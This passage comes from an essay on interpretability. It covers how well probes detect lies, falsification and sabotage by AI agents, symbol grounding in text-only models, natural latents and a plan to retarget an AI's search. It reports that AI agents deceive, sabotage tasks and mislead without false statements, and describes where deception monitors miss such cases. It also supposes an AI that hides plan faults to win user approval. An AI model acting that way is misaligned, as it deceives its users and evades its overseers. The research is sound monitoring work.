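Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then compared several detectors. The probe from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reads activations during the answer. The "did you lie" probe reads them afterwards, while the model answers that question. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions instead of activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

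| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The Apollo probe's ranking score suggests that the probe still picks up some signal, but that the threshold for calling something a lie no longer fits. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold using ordinary conversations, and choosing a better one would require known examples of the new kind of lie.

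An earlier study, from 2025, reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

A probe can also have a high ranking score and still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had a ranking score of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with the threshold set to allow 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so a longer run is more likely to set off at least one. At the 2% setting, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of a false alarm if false alarms were independent.

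The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the runs. The probe therefore detects something in how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the records, and can't be detecting an intention in the model that did the falsifying. The result is evidence about input grounding, and detecting that representation may be enough for monitoring.

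*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results with falsehood probes on agents that sabotage a task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate language model or the agent's own reports did. For the largest Qwen model tested, the probe's lead over the separate model was 25 to 28 percentage points. This again concerns input grounding, because flagging a step can count as a success whether the probe responds to falsehood or to something else that accompanies sabotage.

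Even a probe that detected every false statement would miss cases where a model misleads without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them do this reliably.

The same distinctions apply when a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, mentions a feature for deception or for awareness of being tested. The texts that activate such a feature are evidence about its input grounding, and suppressing it tests how the model uses it. But neither shows that a feature labeled as test awareness represents being tested, rather than text that looks artificial or a scene from a story about AI.

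### Using a detector whose meaning is uncertain

One can reply that a monitor's purpose is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, so we don't need to know exactly what the monitor detects. The garden controller can switch off the sprinkler after rain whether its variable stands for rain or for water in the gauge, as long as only rain fills the gauge. Cooney and colleagues use "the weak hope" for the corresponding view that a lie detector can contribute to an audit even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

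The reply seems right for deciding which cases to examine. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 runs are dishonest, and that a detector catches 57% of these and flags 2% of the honest ones. It raises 57 correct alarms and 198 false ones. A person who checks these 255 runs will find 57 dishonest ones, while a random selection of the same size would contain two or three. But 43 dishonest runs remain among the 9,745 that the detector passed, so the absence of an alarm only lowers the chance of dishonesty from 1% to about 0.4%.

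For this to work, the correlation has to hold in the setting where people use the detector. They need to test it there on cases that separate dishonesty from its likely correlates, such as role-play and disobedience, and test it again after any further training of the model. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained into harmful behaviour, the new truth direction was about 55 degrees from the old one. False alarms must be few enough for people to investigate, and people must have other evidence, such as logs or test results, that can confirm or overturn an alarm.

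These conditions don't support what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope, that a detector could justify, with 95% confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal". That claim is about belief, so a correlate of belief isn't enough, and the detector has to be reliable when it flags nothing as well as when it flags something. Researchers also have no real examples of highly capable models with hidden harmful goals, so they can't measure the detector's error rate on them. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well beyond current methods and the weak hope plausible.

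## Colour and place words in models trained only on text

Asking whether a model believes that Paris is in France assumes that something inside the model is about Paris. A model trained only on text has encountered cities and colours only through what people wrote about them. Yet such models arrange colour words roughly the way people see colours, and place names roughly the way the places lie on the globe. Philosophers disagree about whether this match, or anything else about the models, makes their internal states refer to colours and places. Leading models now learn from images as well, but the question is easiest to isolate in text-only models.

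### The symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990, is how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Early programs avoided this problem because programmers supplied the connections between symbols and things. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed in 1968, could follow typed commands to move blocks in a simulated world because hand-written rules tied the word "block" to the simulated blocks.

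Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the grounding problem remains, because vectors connected only to other vectors are no more connected to the world than symbols connected only to other symbols. They distinguish world grounding from four other things that researchers call grounding: links from a word to sensory representations, to other words, to a database of facts, or to what another speaker understands by it. All four link representations to other representations, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world.

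In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a very clever octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. It has never encountered a coconut or a tree on land, so its replies about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the person reading them.

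Harnad's own solution is to connect some words to things directly. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, says that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but that a person must learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name. He thinks a language model has no such words, and that only a robot that learned to recognise and handle things would have a chance of acquiring them.

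### Colour words and compass directions

Colour makes a convenient test because researchers can measure how similar two colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used the 18 most common names that 51 people gave to 330 coloured chips. They located the chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look, and compared this arrangement with that of the same words in language models trained on text. They checked whether terms that are close together in one space are also close in the other, and they tried to learn a linear map between the spaces. Both methods showed a significant match, which was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

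Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model can work out a whole family of words from examples of a few. They gave GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models prompts with solved examples. Some examples showed a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the answer was the position of the 1, such as "right" or "northeast". Others gave a colour's red, green and blue values, such as 255, 0, 0, and the answer was its name. In the harder version, the examples left out some of the direction or colour words being tested. The model might see examples of north and east and then have to name the position of a 1 in the south, or see shades of red and then have to name navy blue.

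GPT-3 had probably seen tables of colour codes in training, so the researchers included a control for memory. They rotated the compass by a quarter, a half or three quarters of a circle, so a prompt might use "north" for the east side of the grid. They also swapped pairs such as left and right, and rotated the space of colours. These changes preserve the relations between the words. In another control, they assigned the words at random, which destroys the relations. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

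| Test | True world | Rotated or swapped | Random | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, words such as "left" | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| New grids, compass directions | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| New words such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| New compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| New colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 made many errors, and the colour scores are generous because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The smaller models mostly failed to beat guessing on the position and compass tests. But GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse in the random ones. This suggests that it had learned how north relates to south and east, and used the examples in the prompt to determine which way was north. The grids and colour codes are also text, so the test connects words with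 a written representation of directions, not with directions themselves.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the activations of the Llama-2 models encode where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City. They also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, of artworks such as songs and films, and of news headlines.

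On new names, the probes for the largest model had an R² of 0.911 for the world and 0.864 for the United States, but only 0.359 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. For the three kinds of date, R² was between 0.746 and 0.885. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

A probe could get a good score even if the model had no map. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn the coordinates of each country's centre from its training data, not from the model, and assign them to every place in that country.

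To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. The error was 7.1% in the ordinary test and 16.4% for left-out countries, still far below the 50% that guessing would give. For boroughs of New York, it rose to 43.3%. The probes put the left-out countries roughly in the right place relative to other countries, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned a map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude. They can't rule out that the model instead has many overlapping features for regions of different sizes.

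These probes meet Harding's condition of information but not her condition of use. There is some evidence of use for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one neuron at various values while Llama-2-7b completed a statement that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted.

### What distances leave open

Suppose that a model could recover the exact distances between cities on a flat plain. City A is 40 km from B and 30 km from C, and B is 50 km from C. On one map that fits, A is at (0, 0), B is at (40, 0) and C is at (0, 30). If x is a city's position on this map, we can make another map that fits by moving each city to

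Qx + t

where t is any shift and Q is any rotation or reflection. For two cities x and y, the shift cancels and Q doesn't change lengths:

|(Qx + t) − (Qy + t)| = |Q(x − y)| = |x − y|

The distances therefore don't determine the two numbers in t, the angle of rotation, or whether the map is flipped. Learning where A is fixes t, but the map can still rotate around A or flip. Learning where B is fixes the rotation, but C could still be at (0, 30) or (0, −30), on opposite sides of the line through A and B. Learning where C is settles this and determines the position of every other city. A third city on the line through A and B would not help, because it stays in the same place when the map flips across that line. In a three-dimensional space such as CIELAB, we need four anchors that don't all lie in one plane.

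People supplied the anchors in both experiments, Patel and Pavlick in the prompt and Gurnee and Tegmark in the probe's training data. If Llama-2 had an exact map, the known countries should have been enough to locate the missing one, so the errors suggest that its map is warped or has gaps. Harnad's 1,000 words are also anchors. A dictionary needs many more anchors than a map because definitions constrain one another much less tightly than distances do.

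Statements such as "the sun rises in the east" don't anchor text to the world, because they tie words only to other words. On a planet that was an exact mirror image of the Earth, people would say "left" and "east" for what we call right and west. Its libraries would contain the same sentences as ours, apart from reports of a few particle physics experiments in which the laws of physics differ for left and right. If we ignore those reports, a model trained there would be identical to one trained here, even though the cities named in its training text would be different cities, in mirror-image positions.

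### Matching words with pictures

Someone with an atlas can work out more. Suppose it shows three cities that are 30, 40 and 50 km apart. Only one assignment of the names A, B and C fits, because all the distances differ. If two distances were equal, we could swap two of the names and the assignment would still fit. The structure of Wentworth's unlabelled diagram narrowed down its names in the same way.

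Image models can serve as the atlas. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. It found precise linear maps between the two kinds of space, and larger models matched better. But learning such a map requires examples that pair words with images, which act as anchors. Without them, a computer has to match words to images by comparing the distances within each space, as with the three cities. In 2025 Dominik Schnaus and others reported that this often works.

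Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, objects that resemblance between two spaces is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. He also argues that the methods used to align them contaminate the system with outside meaning, presumably because the people who choose the pairs already know what the words refer to. Unpaired matching would avoid that problem but would not answer the objection about resemblance. The image model's states are also vectors, so they too need something to connect them with the world.

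Resemblance alone is also too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, for any given structure, any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation. Three coins in a drawer match the cities if we define a relation that assigns 30, 40 and 50 to the three pairs of coins. Contrived alignment maps raise a similar problem in the equality task. We could count only natural relations, such as distance in kilometres, but this would exclude the coins and not the cities on the mirror planet, which are the same distances apart as ours.

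### Roles, causes and functions

Theories of content are attempts to explain what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Conceptual-role theories, such as the one Ned Block defended in 1986, identify a state's content with its role in reasoning. They work well for "and", whose meaning lies almost entirely in the inferences it allows. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that relations among a language model's internal states probably also capture important aspects of the meaning of other words. They argued that this kind of meaning doesn't depend on reference.

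The experiments on colours and directions fit this theory well. But if only roles inside the model count, the models on the two planets have the same contents, so neither has a state that stands for our Paris in particular. A defender can accept this and deny that reference matters so much, or can count roles that extend into the world, such as using "red" to pick ripe tomatoes. The states of a text-only model have no such roles until someone connects the model to a camera.

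According to causal and informational theories, what a state represents depends on what it carries information about and how it came to do so. People visited Paris and wrote about it, and the model was trained on their texts. The models on the two planets therefore represent different cities, since each model's states trace back to the cities of its own planet.

Such a chain is indirect, but so are many of ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been in contact with it, because they learned the word from others. Harnad would answer that these people understand what they are told through words they have learned directly, and that the chain can't consist only of words.

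Another difficulty is that the model's state carries information about many links in the chain, including Paris, what writers believed about Paris, and the word "Paris". A theory based on information alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents, just as it doesn't determine whether a rain gauge represents rain or the water inside it. It also has trouble accounting for error, because if many people write that a demolished tower is still standing, the model's state carries accurate information about what they wrote.

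According to theories of selected function, also called teleosemantics, a state may carry information about many things, but it stands for the one that evolution or learning selected it to track. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, for example, and evolution kept them because this helped animals see. When such a neuron fires without an edge, its state is a misrepresentation because the neuron has failed at its function.

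### The argument that language models can refer

In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something if it has a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without a camera or a body.

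The texts provide the causal relation. The simplest argument for selection relies on the fine-tuning that follows training on text prediction. People rank the model's answers by criteria that include factual accuracy, a second model learns to predict these rankings, and training adjusts the language model to score well on the second model's predictions. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process because they carry information about the world. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so a model that gives a false answer has failed at something it was trained to do.

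In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough on its own to tie a model's states to the world, most plausibly in a narrow domain such as a board game. A model predicts legal moves better if it tracks the board, so training selects states that track it. For Othello-GPT, this argument favours the view that its states stand for what generated the training games, rather than for a panel of lamps that happens to follow the same rules.

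They also deny that giving a model cameras or a body would be enough to tie its concepts to the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but like a language model, it would have only records of other people's contact with the world. A model that takes in images also needs the right history of learning, or its states may represent only patterns of pixels.

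A weak point in the argument is that human ratings can select for what raters believe rather than what is true. Suppose the raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia. A state that tracks capitals and a state that tracks raters' beliefs about capitals get the same reward for France and Japan, but the second gets more for Australia. The history of selection then favours the raters' beliefs as the state's content. The human simulator in the diamond example had the same advantage. The problem is smaller when careful raters look up the facts, or when training uses automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

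### The frog and the settlers on Mars

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that texts carry traces of the world and that training selects internal states, but he denies that this kind of selection gives them content. Theories of selected function became credible by explaining animals without language. A frog's visual state has the function of detecting flies because frogs whose states tracked flies ate and survived. The frog's states represent the same world that selects them, whereas training selects a language model's states for producing suitable text. The people who rate that text know the world, but training passes on only their verdicts about text, so the model does not gain their contact with the world.

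Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when the fly disappears. Fires are among the distant causes of what a language model has learned about fire, but no fire controls the model's states as it runs. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where they come to use "outside" to mean a deadly near-vacuum. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until it is trained on text by the settlers.

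This example seems to prove less than he wants. A settler could type "we live on Mars" and the model would give different advice without any new training, although that correction would also arrive as text. And a person who knew nothing about the Martian atmosphere would give the same bad advice, yet we would still take them to be talking about the outside. Out-of-date advice shows a lack of current contact, but it doesn't show a lack of reference.

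His point about the raters is stronger. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their summary that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on people. They also describe newer models that learn to control robots from images and instructions. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully, so their selection depends partly on what happens in the world. This wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, who thinks grounding comes from successive encounters in the life of an organism with needs. On his view, adding a camera to a network that trains on large batches of data supplies more data but no such encounters.

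Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree. They ask whether a system's own mechanisms connect symbols with the intended meanings, whether these mechanisms were selected because they led to success, whether meanings survive small disturbances, and whether they combine systematically. They judge that text-only models match the intended meanings fairly well on language tasks, but that the models' mechanisms were not selected for success at tasks in the world. On selection, Quigley and Maynard are therefore closer to Cojocariu than to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

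The philosopher Frances Egan separates two ways of describing a mechanism. The first gives the mathematical function it computes, which is the same wherever it operates. The second is an everyday description, such as "this state represents the edge of an object", which depends on the mechanism's normal surroundings and on what a scientist wants to explain. The same mechanism could therefore have a different everyday description in another environment.

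If we took an Earth-trained model to the mirror planet, its directions would still work, because the inhabitants would hear "turn left" and turn to our right. By the causal and selection theories, its states would still stand for cities on Earth. On Egan's view, a scientist explaining why the inhabitants reach their destinations could describe the same states as standing for the local cities. Egan's view fits interpretability research quite well, because researchers can establish the mechanism first and then choose labels for a purpose. But it also means that a state has no single correct content independent of anyone's interests, and Harnad's question was about that kind of content.

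### Words for the scene and words for speech

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, regard a match between spaces as only a correlation. They wanted to watch a causal link from surroundings to words develop during training, so they trained small networks from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts that record conversations with young children and describe what is happening. They gave every word two tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. The network starts with no link between "book" in a description and "book" in speech, so it has to learn from the data that they go together.

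In one test, the description says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the network's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives the word. They then put another noun, such as "toy", in the description and measured the surprisal at "book" again. The difference is

log [ P(spoken "book" | "book" in the scene) / P(spoken "book" | "toy" in the scene) ]

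If the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.005, for example, the difference would be log 4, or about 1.39. They averaged this difference over 100 nouns, using ten prompts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

The average difference grew steadily during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative to them. It hardly grew in an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Early in training, the words with the largest differences were often those whose two tokens frequently occurred near each other. This correlation later weakened while the average difference kept growing, so simple counts of which tokens occur together don't fully explain the result.

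In a 12-layer transformer, Wu and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that seemed to be involved. "Gather" heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, bring information from earlier words to the scene word. "Aggregate" heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carry information from the scene word to the position just before the spoken one. To test whether the network needs these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the effect with that of doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The surprisal without any intervention was 4.77.

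| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads off instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate | 5.62 | 4.76 |

So the network relies on the aggregate heads but not on the gather heads. If the logarithms are natural, a surprisal of 4.77 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8%, and 5.62 to about 0.4%. The link changes the probability of the right word by a factor of about two, but that probability is low either way.

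This is good evidence about input grounding and use, but the "surroundings" in this experiment are words that a transcriber typed. If the descriptions were in French and the speech in English, similar heads could carry "livre" forward and make "book" more likely, and we would call that translation. A bilingual dictionary also links words to words, and it doesn't tell a reader who knows neither language what they mean. Wu and colleagues call the text-only set-up a proxy and say it is natural to view it as a study of symbol binding, which is how a network connects symbols with one another.

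They also trained networks on conversations about photographs. They replaced the scene tokens with vectors for small patches of the photograph, produced by an image model trained without any text. For the mismatched case, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that showed the object. The effect was smaller but still clear. Late in training, switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

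The photographs bring the network closer to what Harnad and Cojocariu ask for. Light from a real book affects the patches, the heads pass this information on, and repainting the book changes the prediction. But training rewarded the network for predicting what people said about the pictures, so its standard of success still came from text. If the generator painted a book into a photograph of an empty table, the heads would presumably pass that on too. This would be a mistake if the patches stand for books, but not if they stand for things that look like books in a picture. The experiments on the heads are compatible with both interpretations.

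## Which research programmes answer which question

Philosophers can agree about the result of every experiment on a text-only model and still disagree about whether any of its states refer to Paris. Most interpretability researchers set this dispute aside. They study one part of how a model handles concepts and make assumptions about the rest.

The table compares six research programmes. Feature dictionaries are the lists of directions that sparse autoencoders and similar methods produce. Work on natural abstractions is about which concepts different minds would form in the same environment. Propositional interpretability is the search for whole beliefs and goals, such as the belief that a bridge is large, rather than only single concepts such as "bridge".

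| Programme | Question it mainly answers | Typical evidence | What it assumes about the other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis and causal abstraction | Use: which algorithm the network follows | Interventions that change the output as the algorithm predicts | The inputs and outputs already have known meanings |
| Probing | Input grounding: which activations vary with a property | Accuracy on new labelled inputs | The network uses what the probe reads, unless an intervention tests this |
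| Feature dictionaries | Input grounding, and use when researchers also intervene | Passages that activate a feature, and the effects of changing it | The features are the units that later layers work with |
| Neuro-symbolic design | Use, which people settle by writing the rules | Correct answers, sometimes with labels for concepts | Training gives the symbols their intended meanings |
| Natural abstractions | Grounding: which concepts different minds should share | Theorems and simple physical or statistical examples | Networks store these concepts in a form that people can find, and use them |
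| Propositional interpretability | Both: what a system takes to be true and what it aims at | Probes, interventions and written reasoning | A theory of content can turn facts about mechanisms into beliefs and goals |

### How researchers divide the field

Researchers divide interpretability in their own ways, none of which quite matches the division between use and grounding. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) see a change in research on neural networks similar to the one in psychology in the 1960s. Behaviourists had explained what people do by stimulus and response alone, until cognitive scientists began to study mental representations and the processes that act on them. Davies and Khakzar divide the new work on neural networks into semantic interpretation, the study of which properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study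 of which operations it performs on those representations.

This only partly matches the distinction between grounding and use, because their definition of semantic interpretation also covers how the represented properties contribute to behaviour. Removing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku and watching its line breaks would therefore count as semantic interpretation, although the experiment tests use. Semantic interpretation also does not establish world grounding, because a probe can predict a property from activations without showing what the activations stand for.

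Sharkey and colleagues divide the field by where the work starts. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and look for each part's role. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. This division is independent of the one between use and grounding, since researchers using either approach can study what activates a part, what effects it has, or both.

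The starting point affects which mistakes are likely. Researchers who start with a concept can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. This is why they first used Othello probes to look for black and white discs, when the network was tracking "mine" and "theirs". Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so they could hardly have designed a probe for it. Reverse engineering can uncover such unfamiliar variables, but researchers then have to work out what to call them.

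The closest match is a distinction that the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* between algorithmic interpretability, which studies the algorithms a system runs, and representational interpretability, which studies what its internal states stand for. But he also connects use to what a state stands for, noting that most theories of content appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses it, much like Harding's first two conditions. Appeals to information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Appeals to use do better with abstract concepts but often leave several interpretations open, so many theorists now combine the two.

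Definitions of the field can also favour one question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. An account of how a network uses a concept fits this definition easily. It is harder to give such an explanation of what ties the concept to the world, because what a state refers to may depend on facts outside the network that no experiment on the network can reveal.

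### Where a variable gets its meaning

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions and the activations as its memory. Someone taking such a program apart has no variable names, and has to decide how to divide the memory into variables and what each one means. The program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them all, but a description of its variables and operations is much shorter than a list of what it does for every input. Olah therefore thinks finding understandable variables is arguably the central task of interpretability. He adds that in y = x + 5, "the meaning of y and x comes from how they're used" elsewhere in the program.

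Wentworth agrees that the variables matter most, but he expects their meaning to come from what they correspond to outside the program. Suppose a program computes y = x + 5 and, if y is at least 65, prints "You can retire within five years". Then x is clearly a person's age. If the program switched on a lamp instead, x could be an age, a temperature or a speed. The first program's use of x settles what x means because we can read the message. Olah relies on something similar when he says that we generally understand a network's inputs and outputs.

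If Olah is right, researchers should concentrate on splitting activations into separate units and tracing the operations between them, and the labels will follow from that work. He considers modularity helpful but less essential, because a program written as one giant function is still easier to follow than one whose memory nobody can divide into variables. If Wentworth is right, researchers could finish that work and still not know what the units stand for. They would also need a theory of which real-world things minds form concepts of.

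Olah's approach may need some of that theory too. Researchers still have to choose among many possible lists of features, a problem that *Methodological disaster zone* also raises. Olah wants a definition of "feature" that includes a car detector but excludes a detector for cars and cats. He writes that the car detector seems to correspond to an important latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain what we observe, whereas the other looks like an arbitrary mixture. Whether cars make a better category than cars and cats together depends partly on the world.

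### Concepts that two minds can share

Wentworth and David Lorell approach this problem through ordinary language. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they imagine Carol telling a story in which a fox jumps. Alice and Bob hear the sentence, and each updates an internal model of the world. But their models may contain different variables, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to understand the sentence in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call this the problem of interoperable semantics. Translating a network's concepts into human ones raises the same problem.

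Children can learn a new word from a few examples. A million black or white pixels can form 2^1,000,000 different images, and a child who considered every way of sorting them into "fox" and "not fox" would need a label for each image. So children must already have a fairly short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell want a class of variables that is small enough to explain how children learn from so few examples, but rich enough to cover most everyday words. They also want to be able to match one agent's variables with another's.

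Their candidate is the natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable in somebody's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty.

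Two gardens without sprinklers are close enough that rain falls on both or on neither. Each morning Alice and Bob get a note about each garden, recording whether the lawn is wet and whether a cat has visited. Different cats visit the two gardens, independently of each other and of the weather. Whether it rained is a natural latent for these notes. We can learn it from either note by checking whether the lawn is wet, and once we know it, reading one note doesn't help us predict the other.

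Suppose that Alice's latent variable is rain, while Bob's combines rain with the cat in the first garden. Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, and anyone who knows its value can work out Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, and Bob's latent variables account for every connection between those observations, then any natural latent in Alice's model is a function of Bob's latent variables. Roughly, Bob's variables must contain any information that appears in both notes, because they account for every connection between the notes.

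They also prove that no other kind of latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob may use the whole first note as his latent variable, because once he knows that note, nothing in it is left to depend on the second. For her guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of the first note. Bob may equally use the second note, so her variable must also be a function of that one, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice used rain and the first garden's cat together, Bob could use rain alone, and nobody could recover the cat from his variable. When both agents' variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

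Temperature is the standard physical example. We can estimate the temperature of a whole container of gas from a small region of it. Once we know the temperature, the movements of molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in a distant region. Both conditions hold only approximately here, but by the theorem, if the errors in them are small, so is the uncertainty that remains when we translate.

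Wentworth and Lorell measured this uncertainty on a dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and compared the groups it found. The first run's group label had an uncertainty of 1.57 bits, about as much as a choice among three equally common groups. Knowing the second run's label reduced this to 0.22 bits. The approximation errors in the two conditions allow up to 0.37 bits, although that bound ignores the small differences between the two runs' predictions.

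### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

A network and a person may not meet the theorem's assumptions. *Natural Latents* assumes that the two make exactly the same predictions about the same observations. In the semantics post, Wentworth and Lorell had already tried to allow for approximate agreement, but their first method didn't work.

The two agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that they share a sense of which things are near each other in space and time. That seems reasonable for two people looking at gardens, but a language model receives tokens, whose order reflects the position of words in a text rather than of things in the world.

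Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only that Alice's concept is some function, however complicated, of Bob's latent variables. A network that stored the first note in full would satisfy it without having any internal state devoted to rain. Functions this unrestricted can mislead, as shown by the contrived maps that gave untrained models perfect scores. To locate a concept in a network, researchers need to know how the network stores it, and Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of his research, describes that problem as wide open. He says that natural latents reveal much more about what information has to pass between parts of a system than about how to represent it.

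The theorem also relates one model's variables to another's, and takes the link between observations and the world as given. Two models, one trained on Earth and the other on its mirror-image planet, would make the same predictions about the same texts. If one model had a natural latent for a city, we could compute its value from the other model's variables, even though causal theories of content imply that the two models' states stand for different cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this kind of link to another speaker's understanding from world grounding.

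Finally, a natural latent may not exist for the concepts that people care about most. A commenter on *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, in which case an AI with a different kind of mind wouldn't form them by itself. This seems more serious than the technical gaps, because better mathematics could close those gaps without making such concepts natural. A network may also rely on concepts that have no human counterpart, and a search for only shared concepts would miss them.

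### Retargeting the search

Wentworth wants to find shared concepts partly because of a plan he published in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that an advanced AI has an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever goal it currently has. Researchers would then do three things:

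1. Find the internal concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that its goal is that concept.

Finding the concept is a matter of grounding, while finding and rewiring the search is a matter of use. Succeeding at only one would achieve little and might do harm. Suppose engineers rewire the search correctly, but the state they took to represent what the user intends actually represents what the user would approve of. The AI would then look for plans that win approval, and some of the best would involve hiding their faults from the user. A lie detector that tracks a close correlate of lying can still be useful as long as the correlation holds. Relying on a correlate is riskier in a search, because the search may favour exactly the plans for which the correlation fails.

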